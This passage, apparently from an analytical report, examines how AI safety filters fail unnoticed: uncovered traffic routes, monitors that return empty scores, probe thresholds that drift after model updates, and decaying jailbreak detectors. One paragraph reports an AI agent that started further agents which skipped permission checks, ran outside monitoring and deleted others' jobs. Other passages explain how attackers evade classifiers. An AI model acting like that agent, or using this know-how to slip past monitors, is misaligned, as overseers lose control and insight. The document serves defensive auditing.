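The discovery also forced Anthropic to correct an earlier safety assessment. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed real-time classifiers and the manual vetting of users exempted from them among the protections. All 50,000 contractors had in effect received such an exemption, but Anthropic had vetted none of them. In August the company wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback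 platforms as a risk surface", and it changed the February rating to low. The original rating was already wrong when Anthropic published it, and the filter had not become worse between the two assessments.

Anthropic also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. thezvi thinks this is the right worry, and adds that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had bypassed them without needing a jailbreak.

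### Why repeating the release test could not find the gap

This failure was not drift, because neither an updated component nor a new kind of request caused it. The classifiers may have worked perfectly on all the traffic they received. If Anthropic had repeated its release test on that traffic every day for eleven months, the results would have been good each time.

The size of the blind spot is easy to calculate. Let m be the miss rate on the traffic that the filter covers, and u the share of all harmful requests that arrive by a route it doesn't cover. Every harmful request on the uncovered route gets through, so

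overall miss rate = (1 − u) × m + u

Suppose m is 5% and u is 2%. The overall miss rate is then 0.98 × 5% + 2%, or 6.9%, but a test on covered traffic will always give 5%. A perfect classifier would reduce m to zero, but 2% of harmful requests would still get through.

Replaying a real miss would also be misleading. Suppose a contractor's transcript shows that the model answered a harmful request, and an auditor sends that request through both the archived filter and the current one. If both block it, the auditor might conclude that the filter had no problem with this request. When the current filter blocks a request on every replay but let it through in service, the auditor should check the route the request took before examining the classifier any further.

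Radiotherapy clinics have a similar problem with errors in commissioning, the measurements that set up a machine before its first patient. Routine checks compare the machine with those measurements, so they carry any error forward.

A company can look for uncovered routes without testing the classifier. For each route by which requests arrive, it can compare the number of answers the model gave with the number of scores the filter recorded. On the contractor platforms, this would have shown about 133 million exchanges and no scores. The two counts have to come from separate systems, because a single setting that suppressed both would leave both at zero and hide the gap. The company can also send a request that a working filter is certain to block from every kind of account, including accounts for staff, vendors and testers. One such request per route is enough to show that the blocking is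 off.

The 378 red-teaming transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged came from contractors who were deliberately trying to get harmful answers, and no classifier blocked their requests. The contractors may not have found this odd, because someone hired to test how a model behaves has little reason to expect a separate filter to step in and may not know that one exists. A red-teaming exercise can expose a missing filter only if the testers know what a block looks like and have been told to report when one is missing.

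### A monitor that returns no score

A filter can also run on all the traffic and still do nothing. Suppose a company scores each request with a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. To save money, the company limits the model's replies to 16 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The model can easily use all 16 on its working and return an empty reply. If the program that reads the replies treats an empty one as a default score, every request gets the same verdict.

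If the default is above the threshold, the filter blocks everything, users complain within minutes and someone fixes it. If the default is below the threshold, the filter passes everything. Its miss rate is then 100%, but its false-positive rate is zero, so a company that mainly watches for wrongly blocked customers would see an excellent result. The faults that last for months will therefore mostly be the ones that let requests through.

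A release test with even a few harmful items would expose a monitor that never returns a score, if the test uses the same reply limit as the live system. Partial failures are harder to recognize. Suppose the monitor's reply is cut off for 20% of harmful requests, and the monitor misses 5% of the rest. The total miss rate is 20% + 0.8 × 5%, or 24%. This looks like the result of a weak classifier, so the company might spend weeks retraining it when it only needed to raise the limit. The company can avoid this by recording "no score" as a separate outcome and deciding in advance how the system should respond, such as by blocking the request or passing it to another check.

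The same fault can be present at release or appear later. A limit of 16 tokens is more than enough for a model that replies with a single number, and a company might have set it for such a model years ago. If the company released the filter with a reasoning model and this limit, the failure was there from the start. If it switched to the reasoning model later, the update broke a working filter, which is drift. The empty replies look the same in both cases, so the auditor needs to know when the model and the limit last changed.

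### How much a clean release test rules out

Even when a filter covers all traffic and returns a score every time, a release test without a single miss proves less than it seems to. Suppose the filter's true miss rate is p. The chance that it catches one randomly chosen harmful item is 1 − p, and the chance that it catches n independent items in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

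(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 items and no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1%.

| Harmful items tested, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
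| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass the 300-item test without a miss about 22% of the time. If the 300 items are split evenly among ten kinds of harm, the rule gives a bound of about 10% on the miss rate for any one kind, because each kind has only 30 items.

The bound assumes that the test items are independent, but rewordings of the same request are not. If a test set contains 20 harmful requests, each worded 15 ways, its 300 items may provide only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the bound is then about 14%.

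The bound also holds only for the kind of input the testers sampled. If all 300 items were short questions in English, the result gives no bound for long documents or other languages. A test on ordinary customer traffic gave no bound for the contractor platforms, where the true miss rate was 100%. Attackers make this problem worse because they look for inputs that get through and then send more of them, so the miss rate in practice can be far higher than a random sample would show.

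A clean release test is weak evidence that a failure found later arose after release. Suppose a filter caught all 300 items at release and misses 3 of the same items today. By the exact paired test, if neither version is worse, all three disagreements would still go against the newer version one time in eight. It would take five new misses to bring that chance below 5%. If the 3 misses come from a new set of 300 items, there is even less reason to suspect a change, since a filter with a constant miss rate of 0.5% misses 3 or more out of 300 about 19% of the time.

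The rule of three also shows how little a random check could add to Anthropic's search. If staff had read 300 randomly chosen exchanges from the contractor platforms and found nothing harmful, the upper bound would be 1%, or 1.33 million of the 133 million exchanges. To show that fewer than 100 were harmful, they would have to read about 4 million and again find none harmful. For something this rare, a company has little choice but to have a model search everything, and it then needs to know how often the model misses harmful exchanges. It can estimate this by hiding known harmful transcripts in the archive and counting how many the model finds.

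The same arithmetic applies when a monitor checks only part of the traffic. Anthropic also monitors its own staff's AI agents, and according to thezvi's summary, one of these monitors checks 0.2% of a certain class of internal traffic. Each bad event in that traffic has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. There would have to be about 1,500 such events (3/0.002) for the chance of sampling at least one to reach 95%, and the monitor would still have to classify the sampled event as bad.

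### How hidden failures come to light

Several other failures Anthropic has disclosed give some idea of how companies find such problems. In April 2026 an outside tip led the company to contractors who had obtained an API key (a password for programs) and were using its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without any biological classifiers that block content. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

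In another case, old instructions caused an AI agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside the company's monitoring. Staff noticed only because one of these agents deleted many of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but ai.rud.is points out that there is no monitoring record to confirm this.

A third failure involved filters on training data, not filters that protect a model in use. They were supposed to exclude certain research transcripts about misbehaving AI. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic explains that the filters were misconfigured and had removed none of these transcripts for several generations of models. Staff found out while investigating a recent model's worrying behavior. It's unclear from the passage whether the filters had ever worked, which an auditor would need to find out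 first.

These three failures came to light through an outsider's tip, visible damage and an investigation into something else, not through scheduled tests of the safeguards. Three cases from one unusually open company can't show how often scheduled tests succeed, because when a test finds a fault early, staff may fix it the same day and nobody writes about it. But the cases do suggest that a company shouldn't rely on routine tests to discover that a safeguard is missing.

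Outside testers are another way to find weaknesses, because they search for failures, whereas a release test only samples. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Their testers found a range of weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers before and after deployment, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. After reading the August report, thezvi concludes that the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods, but he doubts that it comes close to finding everything a capable attacker could.

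A weakness that testers find six months after deployment may have been there on release day, or an update may have introduced it a week before they found it. The company can tell which only by replaying the testers' inputs on the archived release version, so it should ask them for the exact inputs and store them.

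## What happens when the filter, or the model it reads, is updated?

When a replay shows that a component has changed, the change may be outside the filter. A company can break a probe by replacing the model it reads, even if the filter's own files stay the same.

### How a frozen threshold goes wrong

A company might want its probe to flag 1% of harmless requests. It runs 1,000 harmless prompts through the model, scores them with the probe, and sets the threshold so that ten of them reach it. Later the company installs a newer version of the model but keeps the same probe and threshold. The new model computes somewhat different activations for the same prompts, so the probe gives them different scores. If the harmless prompts now score higher, more than ten of them reach the threshold. If they score lower, fewer do, and any harmful requests whose scores have also dropped below the threshold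 get through.

A fairly small shift in scores can raise the share of harmless prompts that exceed the filter's threshold from 1% to 15%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score when 1% exceed it, and 1.04 above when 15% do. With the same spread, the average therefore has to rise by 2.33 − 1.04, or about 1.3 standard deviations. If the average didn't change, the spread would have to grow to about 2.2 times its old size.

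The same shift downwards would put the threshold 3.6 standard deviations above the average, and the filter would flag about one harmless prompt in 7,000.

### What happened in 16 real updates

Shire and Kim measured how updating a model affects a filter that reads it, using 16 updates of public language models with up to nine billion parameters. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old model with 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the probe and threshold, unchanged, to the new model. They repeated the test for two of the updates on a second dataset, giving 18 cases, or cells. To reduce the influence of chance, they reshuffled the harmless prompts 1,000 times between the group used to set the threshold and the group used to test it.

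In the first phase, eight of nine cells failed closed, meaning that the false-positive rate at least doubled. In the second phase, two of nine failed closed and one failed open, meaning that the rate fell to half or less. The other seven cells stayed between these limits. In the worst case the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks harmful and harmless prompts, fell by 0.0058 in that cell and moved no further in any other. Here are five of the 18:

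| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | 17 | 60% → 21% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base model to chat model | 6.8 | 59% → 32% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 | 58% → 43% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second stage of chat training | 1.05 | 17% → 16% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
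| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 26% → 64% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The first row is the case that went from 1.01% to 15.12%. The 17 is an average of the ratios from the reshuffled splits, so it differs a little from the ratio of the two rates.)

The last row is the dangerous one because the filter's miss rate more than doubled, while its false alarms almost disappeared, which customers would have welcomed. Under the normal approximation, the harmless scores fell by about 0.9 standard deviations and the harmful ones by about 1.0. Since both groups fell by similar amounts, most harmful prompts still outscored most harmless ones, and AUROC hardly changed. We can't tell from this one case how often updates fail open.

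The miss rate went down in all ten fail-closed cells, and this can confuse an audit. Suppose a filter had a weakness at release, and an update that raises all scores hides it. Users complain about the extra flags, so the company raises the threshold, and the old misses come back. An auditor who compares only the last two versions would date the failure to the threshold change. Testing the release version as well would show that the weakness was already there.

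Shifted scores can also disrupt a filter that chains several classifiers. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges on to a larger classifier. If an update lowered the probe's scores by 0.9 standard deviations, the normal approximation gives a new share of about 0.6%, and most of the exchanges the larger classifier used to check would no longer reach it. If the update raised the scores by 1.3 standard deviations, the share would be about 38%, and the company would notice a higher computing bill. The share passed on is easy to log, so an auditor should look for a sudden change in it on the date of each model update.

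Shire and Kim say that the difference between the two phases cannot be credited to the kind of update, so it does not show that turning a base model into a chat model causes most of the damage. Six of the seven updates in the first phase were of this kind, but they also fed every model plain text in that phase and used each chat model's own conversation format in the second. They fixed a rule for choosing the second phase's updates before scoring any of them, and had no such rule for the first.

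The direction of the failure is just as hard to predict, so an auditor who knows that a company replaced its model can't tell from that alone whether to expect more misses or fewer. The main results average the activations over the user's message. When the probe instead read only the last position of the formatted prompt, with its layer chosen again, three cells in the second phase failed open and none failed closed.

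Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one model themselves, training it a little further on new examples. After 25 steps on general instructions, the false-positive rate in the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety training dataset, it was 21 times the target. They interpret this to mean that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. They haven't demonstrated this, and each figure comes from a single training run, but a company shouldn't assume that an update meant to make its model safer won't affect its filter.

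### Which check would have noticed?

After an update, a company can run stored prompts through the new model and check the probe's scores. Shire and Kim compared several ways of turning those scores into an alarm, using 156 cases from the first phase, one for each layer examined in each cell. In about two thirds of these cases, the false-positive rate had doubled or halved.

The first check measures AUROC, which requires both harmful and harmless labeled prompts. It raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. Both limits come from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). The second check needs only harmless prompts. It estimates the share of their scores above the threshold before and after the update, using a normal distribution with the scores' average and spread, and raises an alarm if the estimate has doubled or halved. The third counts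 how many stored harmless prompts reach the threshold. The fourth is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole sets of scores and responds to any difference in their distributions.

| Check | Damaged cases it flagged | Undamaged cases it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count on stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

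The AUROC check missed nearly every damaged case because the updates moved the scores without reordering them much. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised a false alarm in almost half of the undamaged cases, often enough that a company using it would soon learn to ignore it. It did so because it also reacts when the scores of harmless prompts far below the threshold shift, which changes no verdicts.

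It may seem odd that counting isn't perfect, since it measures the false-positive rate directly. The trouble is that only about ten of the 1,000 stored prompts lie above a 1% threshold. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless examples needed to measure a false-positive rate p to within a fraction r of its value:

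n ≈ 4/(r²p)

If a filter flags 1% of harmless requests, measuring that rate to within 25% of its value takes 6,400 examples. With 1,000 examples, the uncertainty is about 63%, which is large when the alarm is supposed to go off if the rate doubles. The estimate from the average and spread uses all 1,000 scores, which makes up for its assumption that they follow a normal distribution. A filter that flags only 0.1% of harmless requests needs ten times as many examples for the same accuracy.

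The estimate must include the spread as well as the average. Shire and Kim tested how well changes in the two explain the new false-positive rate in 63 cases from the second phase. The change estimated from both was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73% for the average alone. In the 22 cases where the rate had moved noticeably, these figures fell to 77% and 41%.

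Checks that use only harmless prompts can miss an update that lowers the scores of one kind of harmful request without changing those of harmless ones. Shire and Kim built such updates on purpose, as an attacker inside a model's supply chain might. They succeeded for one of the three kinds of harm they targeted. In three of five attempts for that kind, detection fell by at least ten percentage points, but neither the AUROC check nor the estimated false-positive rate showed a problem. Testing with 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per kind of harm, kept secret from the attacker, exposed all three. Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attack, and no attacker has tried to get around it. Even so, an auditor looking for misses should include labeled harmful prompts, sorted by kind of harm.

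### Do updates also spoil the ranking?

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much worse failure than a shifted threshold. They trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They then simulated a model update by adding a small amount of random noise to the embeddings. The classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to about 50%, no better than a coin toss. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

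The confidence stayed high because it measures only how far a score lies from the classifier's dividing line, on either side. Noise pushes many scores across the line and far onto the wrong side, where confidence is as high as before. The warning about confidence doesn't depend on the experiment, because confidence is calculated without reference to the right answer.

The fall in AUROC came from noise that Sahoo and colleagues added to the embeddings, not from a model update. Their formula adds noise of about 2% of the embedding's length to each of its 896 numbers separately, so the total length of the noise is 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6 times the length of the embedding. This turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, whereas they describe the noise as a drift of about 2%, or one degree.

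Real updates can rotate activations that far with little effect on the ranking. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them to reasoning models made by distillation, which here means training the base models further on a stronger model's written reasoning. The reported similarities between old and new activations for the same prompt correspond to angles of roughly 16 to 38 degrees. Yet AUROC on the main test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 for these models, and by between −0.006 and +0.027 for chat models made from the same bases.

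Random noise probably moves each text differently, which changes how the texts rank against each other. An update applies the same new weights to every text, so similar texts tend to move together. A linear probe's scores also don't change when texts move at right angles to the probe's direction. The overall size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the filter. Tsatsos found no clear relation between how far an update rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts and how much AUROC changed.

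Parts of the simulation are hard to explain even under its own assumptions. In one version, Sahoo and colleagues add the same vector to every embedding. That should shift all scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost intact, but they report a collapse to chance level here too. Their appendix attributes the collapse to a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79, but at that ratio a typical score would stay on the correct side of the threshold about 95% of the time, well above chance. They acknowledge that their noise may not resemble real updates, and they list the size of drift in production as unknown. The 50% figure shouldn't be used to forecast what an update will do.

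The studies also disagree about whether chat training makes harmful text harder to recognize. Sahoo and colleagues found toxic and harmless comments about 20% less separable in a chat model than in a base model, but the chat model had four billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion. Tsatsos compared models of the same size and family. In all eight comparisons, a new probe trained on the successor ranked prompts slightly better than the original probe had on the base model.

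Tsatsos concludes that probes can be reused after such updates, which is right about how they rank prompts but not about which prompts they flag. At the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled models. Shire and Kim found the same pattern, though in different models, and the threshold here was not tuned to a target.

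Some real updates do damage the ranking. Duan trained probes on two chat models and tested them after two kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The frequency of such drops also varied with the probe's task. Across all updates, they occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal data, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, and 8% for a probe trained to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered nearly all of the loss, so the information was still in the activations, but not where the old probe read it.

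The choice of layer may partly explain why Duan saw so many drops when Shire and Kim saw none in 18 cells. Duan pooled results from six fixed layers, while the 18 cells use the layer where each probe had worked best before the update. In other layers, Shire and Kim also found falls in AUROC of up to 0.106. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, also found that probes lost AUROC after fine-tuning, by 5 to 10 points on average over layers. The studies also differ in their models, prompts and training, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the gap.

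Some updates preserve the probe's ranking and others don't, and the repair depends on which has happened. If the ranking is preserved, a new threshold can be enough, which is how Shire and Kim restored the false-positive rate. Otherwise, the probe itself needs to be changed.

### Replacing the filter itself

A company may also install a new version of the classifier. Retraining changes the scores, so an old threshold of, say, 0.7 may let through a different share of requests. To correct for this, Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, converts each new release's scores to a fixed scale on which 0.5 always means that one harmless input in 1,000 scores higher. In a test on credit-card fraud data, the false-positive rate stayed within 2.3% of its intended value for targets between 10% and 0.1%. The conversion does not account for misses, so a new release can flag the same share of harmless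 requests as the old one but let more harmful ones through.

Newer versions often improve on average but get worse at something. The benchmark paper *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also known as GuardSet-X, tested four generations of Meta's Llama Guard on 23 kinds of content that Instagram's rules prohibit. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flags that are correct. The average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. The score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but the score for hate speech, which the older versions already handled well, fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth.

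The changes are larger outside social media. The benchmark also has test items based on other rules and fields, and subtracting the reported catch rates from 100% gives these miss rates:

| Test items | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging on social media | 64% | 51% | 45% |
| Cybersecurity | 14% | 30% | 24% |
| Law | 13% | 51% | 34% |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 40% | 76% | 97% |

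A company that moved from the second version to the fourth would have a better filter for social media, but it would miss almost all GDPR violations. If the company had tested the new version only on social media, an auditor who later found the GDPR misses might assume the filter had always missed them. Replaying them on the old version would show that the upgrade introduced many but not all of them, since the old version also missed 40%.

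Miss rates alone can also make an updated filter look worse than it is. Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of the harmful items on law, but its F1 there was only 0.62. A filter that flags everything scores 0.67 on a test set that is half harmful. Llama Guard 2 therefore seems to have caught those items largely by flagging nearly everything on the subject. A successor that misses more of them but flags fewer harmless items isn't necessarily worse.

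Versions of a filter may also differ in what they were meant to catch. Meta changed its list of hazards between releases of Llama Guard, which is why Shire and Kim left successive releases out of their main comparison. An auditor should check whether the fourth version's own policy covers the GDPR items before calling the 97% a regression. If the policy covers them, the classifier has become worse at its job and needs retraining. If not, the classifier may be working as Meta intended, and the mistake was to install it in place of a version that had covered more.

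## What happens when the filter stays the same and its traffic changes?

A filter's miss rate can rise because people send different requests than they did at release, even if the company hasn't changed the model, the classifier or the threshold.

The traffic reaching a filter can change in topic, language and method of misuse. Sangfor saw a change in topic when requests about gambling reached a filter whose training had not covered the subject. To compare languages, Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, had the language model gpt-4o-mini rate 49 harmful prompts that an attack program had altered to get past a different classifier. The model missed 8 of them (16%) in English and 18 (37%) in Spanish. If the harmful traffic of a filter with these miss rates went from all English to half Spanish, its overall miss rate would rise from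 16% to about 27%. Methods of misuse change because attackers share what works.

Repeating the release test will not reveal any of this. Ming and colleagues make the same point about public benchmarks, whose coverage does not grow as new jailbreaks appear. The company would need labels for recent traffic, and these arrive late or never. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter misses 5% of those, so that one request in 200,000 is a miss. Reviewers who read 200,000 passed requests a month would expect to find one miss. If the miss rate doubled, they would expect two, and they could not distinguish that increase from chance.

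Monitoring the text itself takes less work, but it can mislead in both directions. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) warn in *DriftGuard* that the overall wording of the traffic may hardly change while misses rise, for instance when abuse of one group grows within a large stream of ordinary comments. A measurable change in wording can also leave the error rate unchanged. They tested a toxicity classifier on comments written later than its training data, and it missed 15.5% of the toxic ones. Updating it with carefully chosen recent examples lowered this to 12.2%. On DynaHate, a collection that people wrote to be hard for classifiers, the update lowered the miss rate from 28.9% to 14.8%. Because DynaHate is a different dataset rather than later traffic from the same source, the larger gain is weak evidence about ordinary drift. Xin and colleagues also chose the examples using true labels, which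 they acknowledge a live service may not have.

### A jailbreak detector over ten months

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the decline of a fixed detector. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are dated requests from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks have their real dates and come mostly from online forums. Piet and colleagues simulated the other 3,000 by drawing ten a day from 76 different jailbreaks in the archive of a website where users voted on which ones worked. Half the time they favored the most popular jailbreaks, and half the time those gaining votes fastest.

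A detector trained on the first month and then left unchanged saw its miss rate rise from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this detector missed 4.2% of the jailbreaks over the whole test period, while one retrained every week missed 0.3%.

The retrained detector needed no human labels after the first month. Each week it classified the new prompts, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct. This worked as well as retraining with true labels. Piet and colleagues attribute this to the slow pace of change, which kept each week's jailbreaks similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to recognize nearly all of them.

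The method is fragile, however. With one week of initial labeled data instead of a month, and 0.3% false positives allowed, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly. When retrained every two months, it missed 4.5%, the same as a detector that was never retrained. Retraining on true labels kept the miss rate at 0.4% or lower. Any jailbreak that the detector misses enters the next training set as a harmless example, so retraining can teach it to keep missing that kind. A company also can't use the detector's own verdicts to measure its miss rate, because every missed jailbreak would be counted as harmless and the result would always be zero.

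Sudden changes in attack methods hurt detection more than gradual ones. Piet and colleagues generated prompts with two automated attack methods that were not in the dataset. Among the prompts that got a harmful answer, the retrained detector caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other. If only 6% of the harmful traffic moved to a method with a 90% miss rate, the overall miss rate would rise from 0.2% to about 5.6%, as much as the fixed detector's decline over nine months. A second monitor caught 51% and 79%. It checks whether a suspicious prompt also gets a model to answer other harmful questions, so it depends on the prompt's effect and not its wording. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months, but it missed more jailbreaks on the main dataset than the retrained detector did.

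The study is good evidence that a fixed detector's performance declines, but weaker evidence of how fast. Most of the jailbreaks come from a simulation with 76 originals, and their timing depends on assumptions about how users choose jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Attackers who can probe a filter and adjust their prompts would probably make its performance decline faster.

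The fixed detector is easier to audit because its weakness was present at release and new traffic only exposed it. The detector retrained weekly went through nearly 40 versions in the same period. Without copies of those versions, nobody could tell whether a particular miss came from new traffic or from a bad week of retraining.

### An alarm on the scores

A company without labels still has a score for every request. Leong tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the scores start to look different. (The Sandoval and Topcu system watches an estimate of how likely each verdict is to be correct.)

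Leong's monitor stores a reference sample of 100 or 200 scores from the start of the stream and never updates it. If the reference followed the traffic, a slow change might never open a gap. The monitor then compares this sample with a sliding window of the same size, which holds the most recent scores. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = the largest value of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)| over all scores x

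Here F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the window's scores are at or below 0.2, the gap at that point is 0.35, so D is at least 0.35.

To choose the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 unchanging streams of harmless prompts and recorded the highest D in each. The alarm level is the 97th percentile of these 50 maxima. The level must be based on maxima because the monitor makes a new comparison at every request, so it has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. But the 97th percentile of 50 values depends almost entirely on the two highest, so the level is rather uncertain.

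The main experiment covered four classifiers: two small ones that Leong fine-tuned, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two large ones, Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five new sources, such as rephrased harmful prompts or known jailbreaks. Combining the classifiers and sources with 20 random repetitions and two window sizes gave 800 cases. A case counted as a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. The monitor met both conditions in 694 cases, or 86.8%. It never missed a change completely. In the other 106 cases, it raised an alarm too early, on the unchanged stream, or both.

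With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 requests. By then about 40% of the window is new, enough to produce a gap of roughly 0.4 if the new scores are far from the old ones.

That speed depends on a very abrupt change, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where the changed inputs made up a constant share of the traffic, the monitor detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when that share reached 20%, and detection then took about 365 requests. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected a share of 4% after about 930 requests. Harmful prompts often make up a far smaller share of real traffic than that, so either monitor could miss a new kind of attack.

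False alarms are the other difficulty. Between 2.0% and 9.5% of unchanged streams of 500 harmless prompts set off an alarm, depending on the classifier. Even at 2%, a service with a million requests a day, or 2,000 such streams, would get about 40 false alarms daily. The test streams came from a single dataset. When Leong mixed in code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The extra prompts were harmless, but their scores were distributed differently. Resetting the alarm level on a representative sample of the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. These figures somewhat understate the problem, because Leong had first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing.

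Leong warns that the experiment measures how well a change in scores is detected, not a loss of accuracy. Many of the alarms probably went off because the classifier correctly gave harmful prompts high scores. Such an alarm means that more harmful requests are arriving, and the filter may be blocking all of them.

The opposite case, a harmful request that gets a low score, is more dangerous because it looks like ordinary traffic. Leong collected 22 prompts that an attack program had altered until DeBERTa let them through, and streamed them past the monitors. DeBERTa's own monitor detected them in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard still gave most of them high scores, and its monitor detected them in 14 of 40 runs.

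This suggests comparing two classifiers' results on the same request. In a larger test, 49 altered prompts got past DeBERTa, and 37 of them could be detected because Llama Guard's results differed markedly from DeBERTa's. An attacker who has both classifiers can try to evade this check by designing prompts to get past both. In a small test on two closely related classifiers, such an attacker succeeded with 6 of 13 prompts.

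A frozen reference also limits what the monitor can show about when a fault began. If a scoring model starts to return empty replies, as in Leong's tests with a 16-token limit, D will jump. But if the fault was already there when the company stored the reference, the window will match the reference. The monitor can only detect changes, so a lack of alerts is no evidence against a failure that was present at release.

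### An automatic repair that failed silently

After an alarm, the company still has no labels for the new traffic. Leong tried to restore a known error rate without labels, using weighted conformal prediction.

Ordinary conformal prediction replaces the filter's verdict with a set of possible labels, which can contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. The company first computes an error value for each of its labeled examples and finds the limit that about 90% of these values stay under. The error value is one minus the score the classifier gave to the correct label. For a new request, the set includes every label whose error value would be under the limit. As long as new requests resemble the labeled examples, the coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the correct label, is about 90%. When the set contains both labels or neither, the filter abstains, and a person can decide.

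Once the traffic changes, the 90% no longer holds. The weighted version tries to fix this by giving more weight to labeled examples that resemble the new traffic. The weight of a text x is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

or how much more common such a text is now than before. To estimate it, Leong trained a simple classifier to tell new texts from old ones by their embeddings. If this classifier gives a text the probability q of being new, its weight is q/(1 − q). Leong kept all weights between 0.1 and 10 so that no single example could dominate.

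For three of the four safety classifiers, every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. Equal weights have almost the same effect as no weights. An embedding here has between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred texts, so the simple classifier could separate old from new perfectly and gave every labeled example a q close to 0. For Text-Moderation, Leong confirmed that this can happen without any change in traffic. When the simple classifier had to separate two random halves of the same traffic, it was right for 94% of the texts it had trained on but did little better than chance on texts it hadn't seen.

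The usual check on such weights is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which becomes small when a few examples carry most of the weight. With 300 weights of 0.1, it is 30²/3 = 300, the best possible value. A company that relied on this check would have concluded that the repair had gone well. These are the coverage figures for rephrased harmful prompts:

| Classifier | Before the change | After, unweighted | After, weighted | Effective sample size |
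|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

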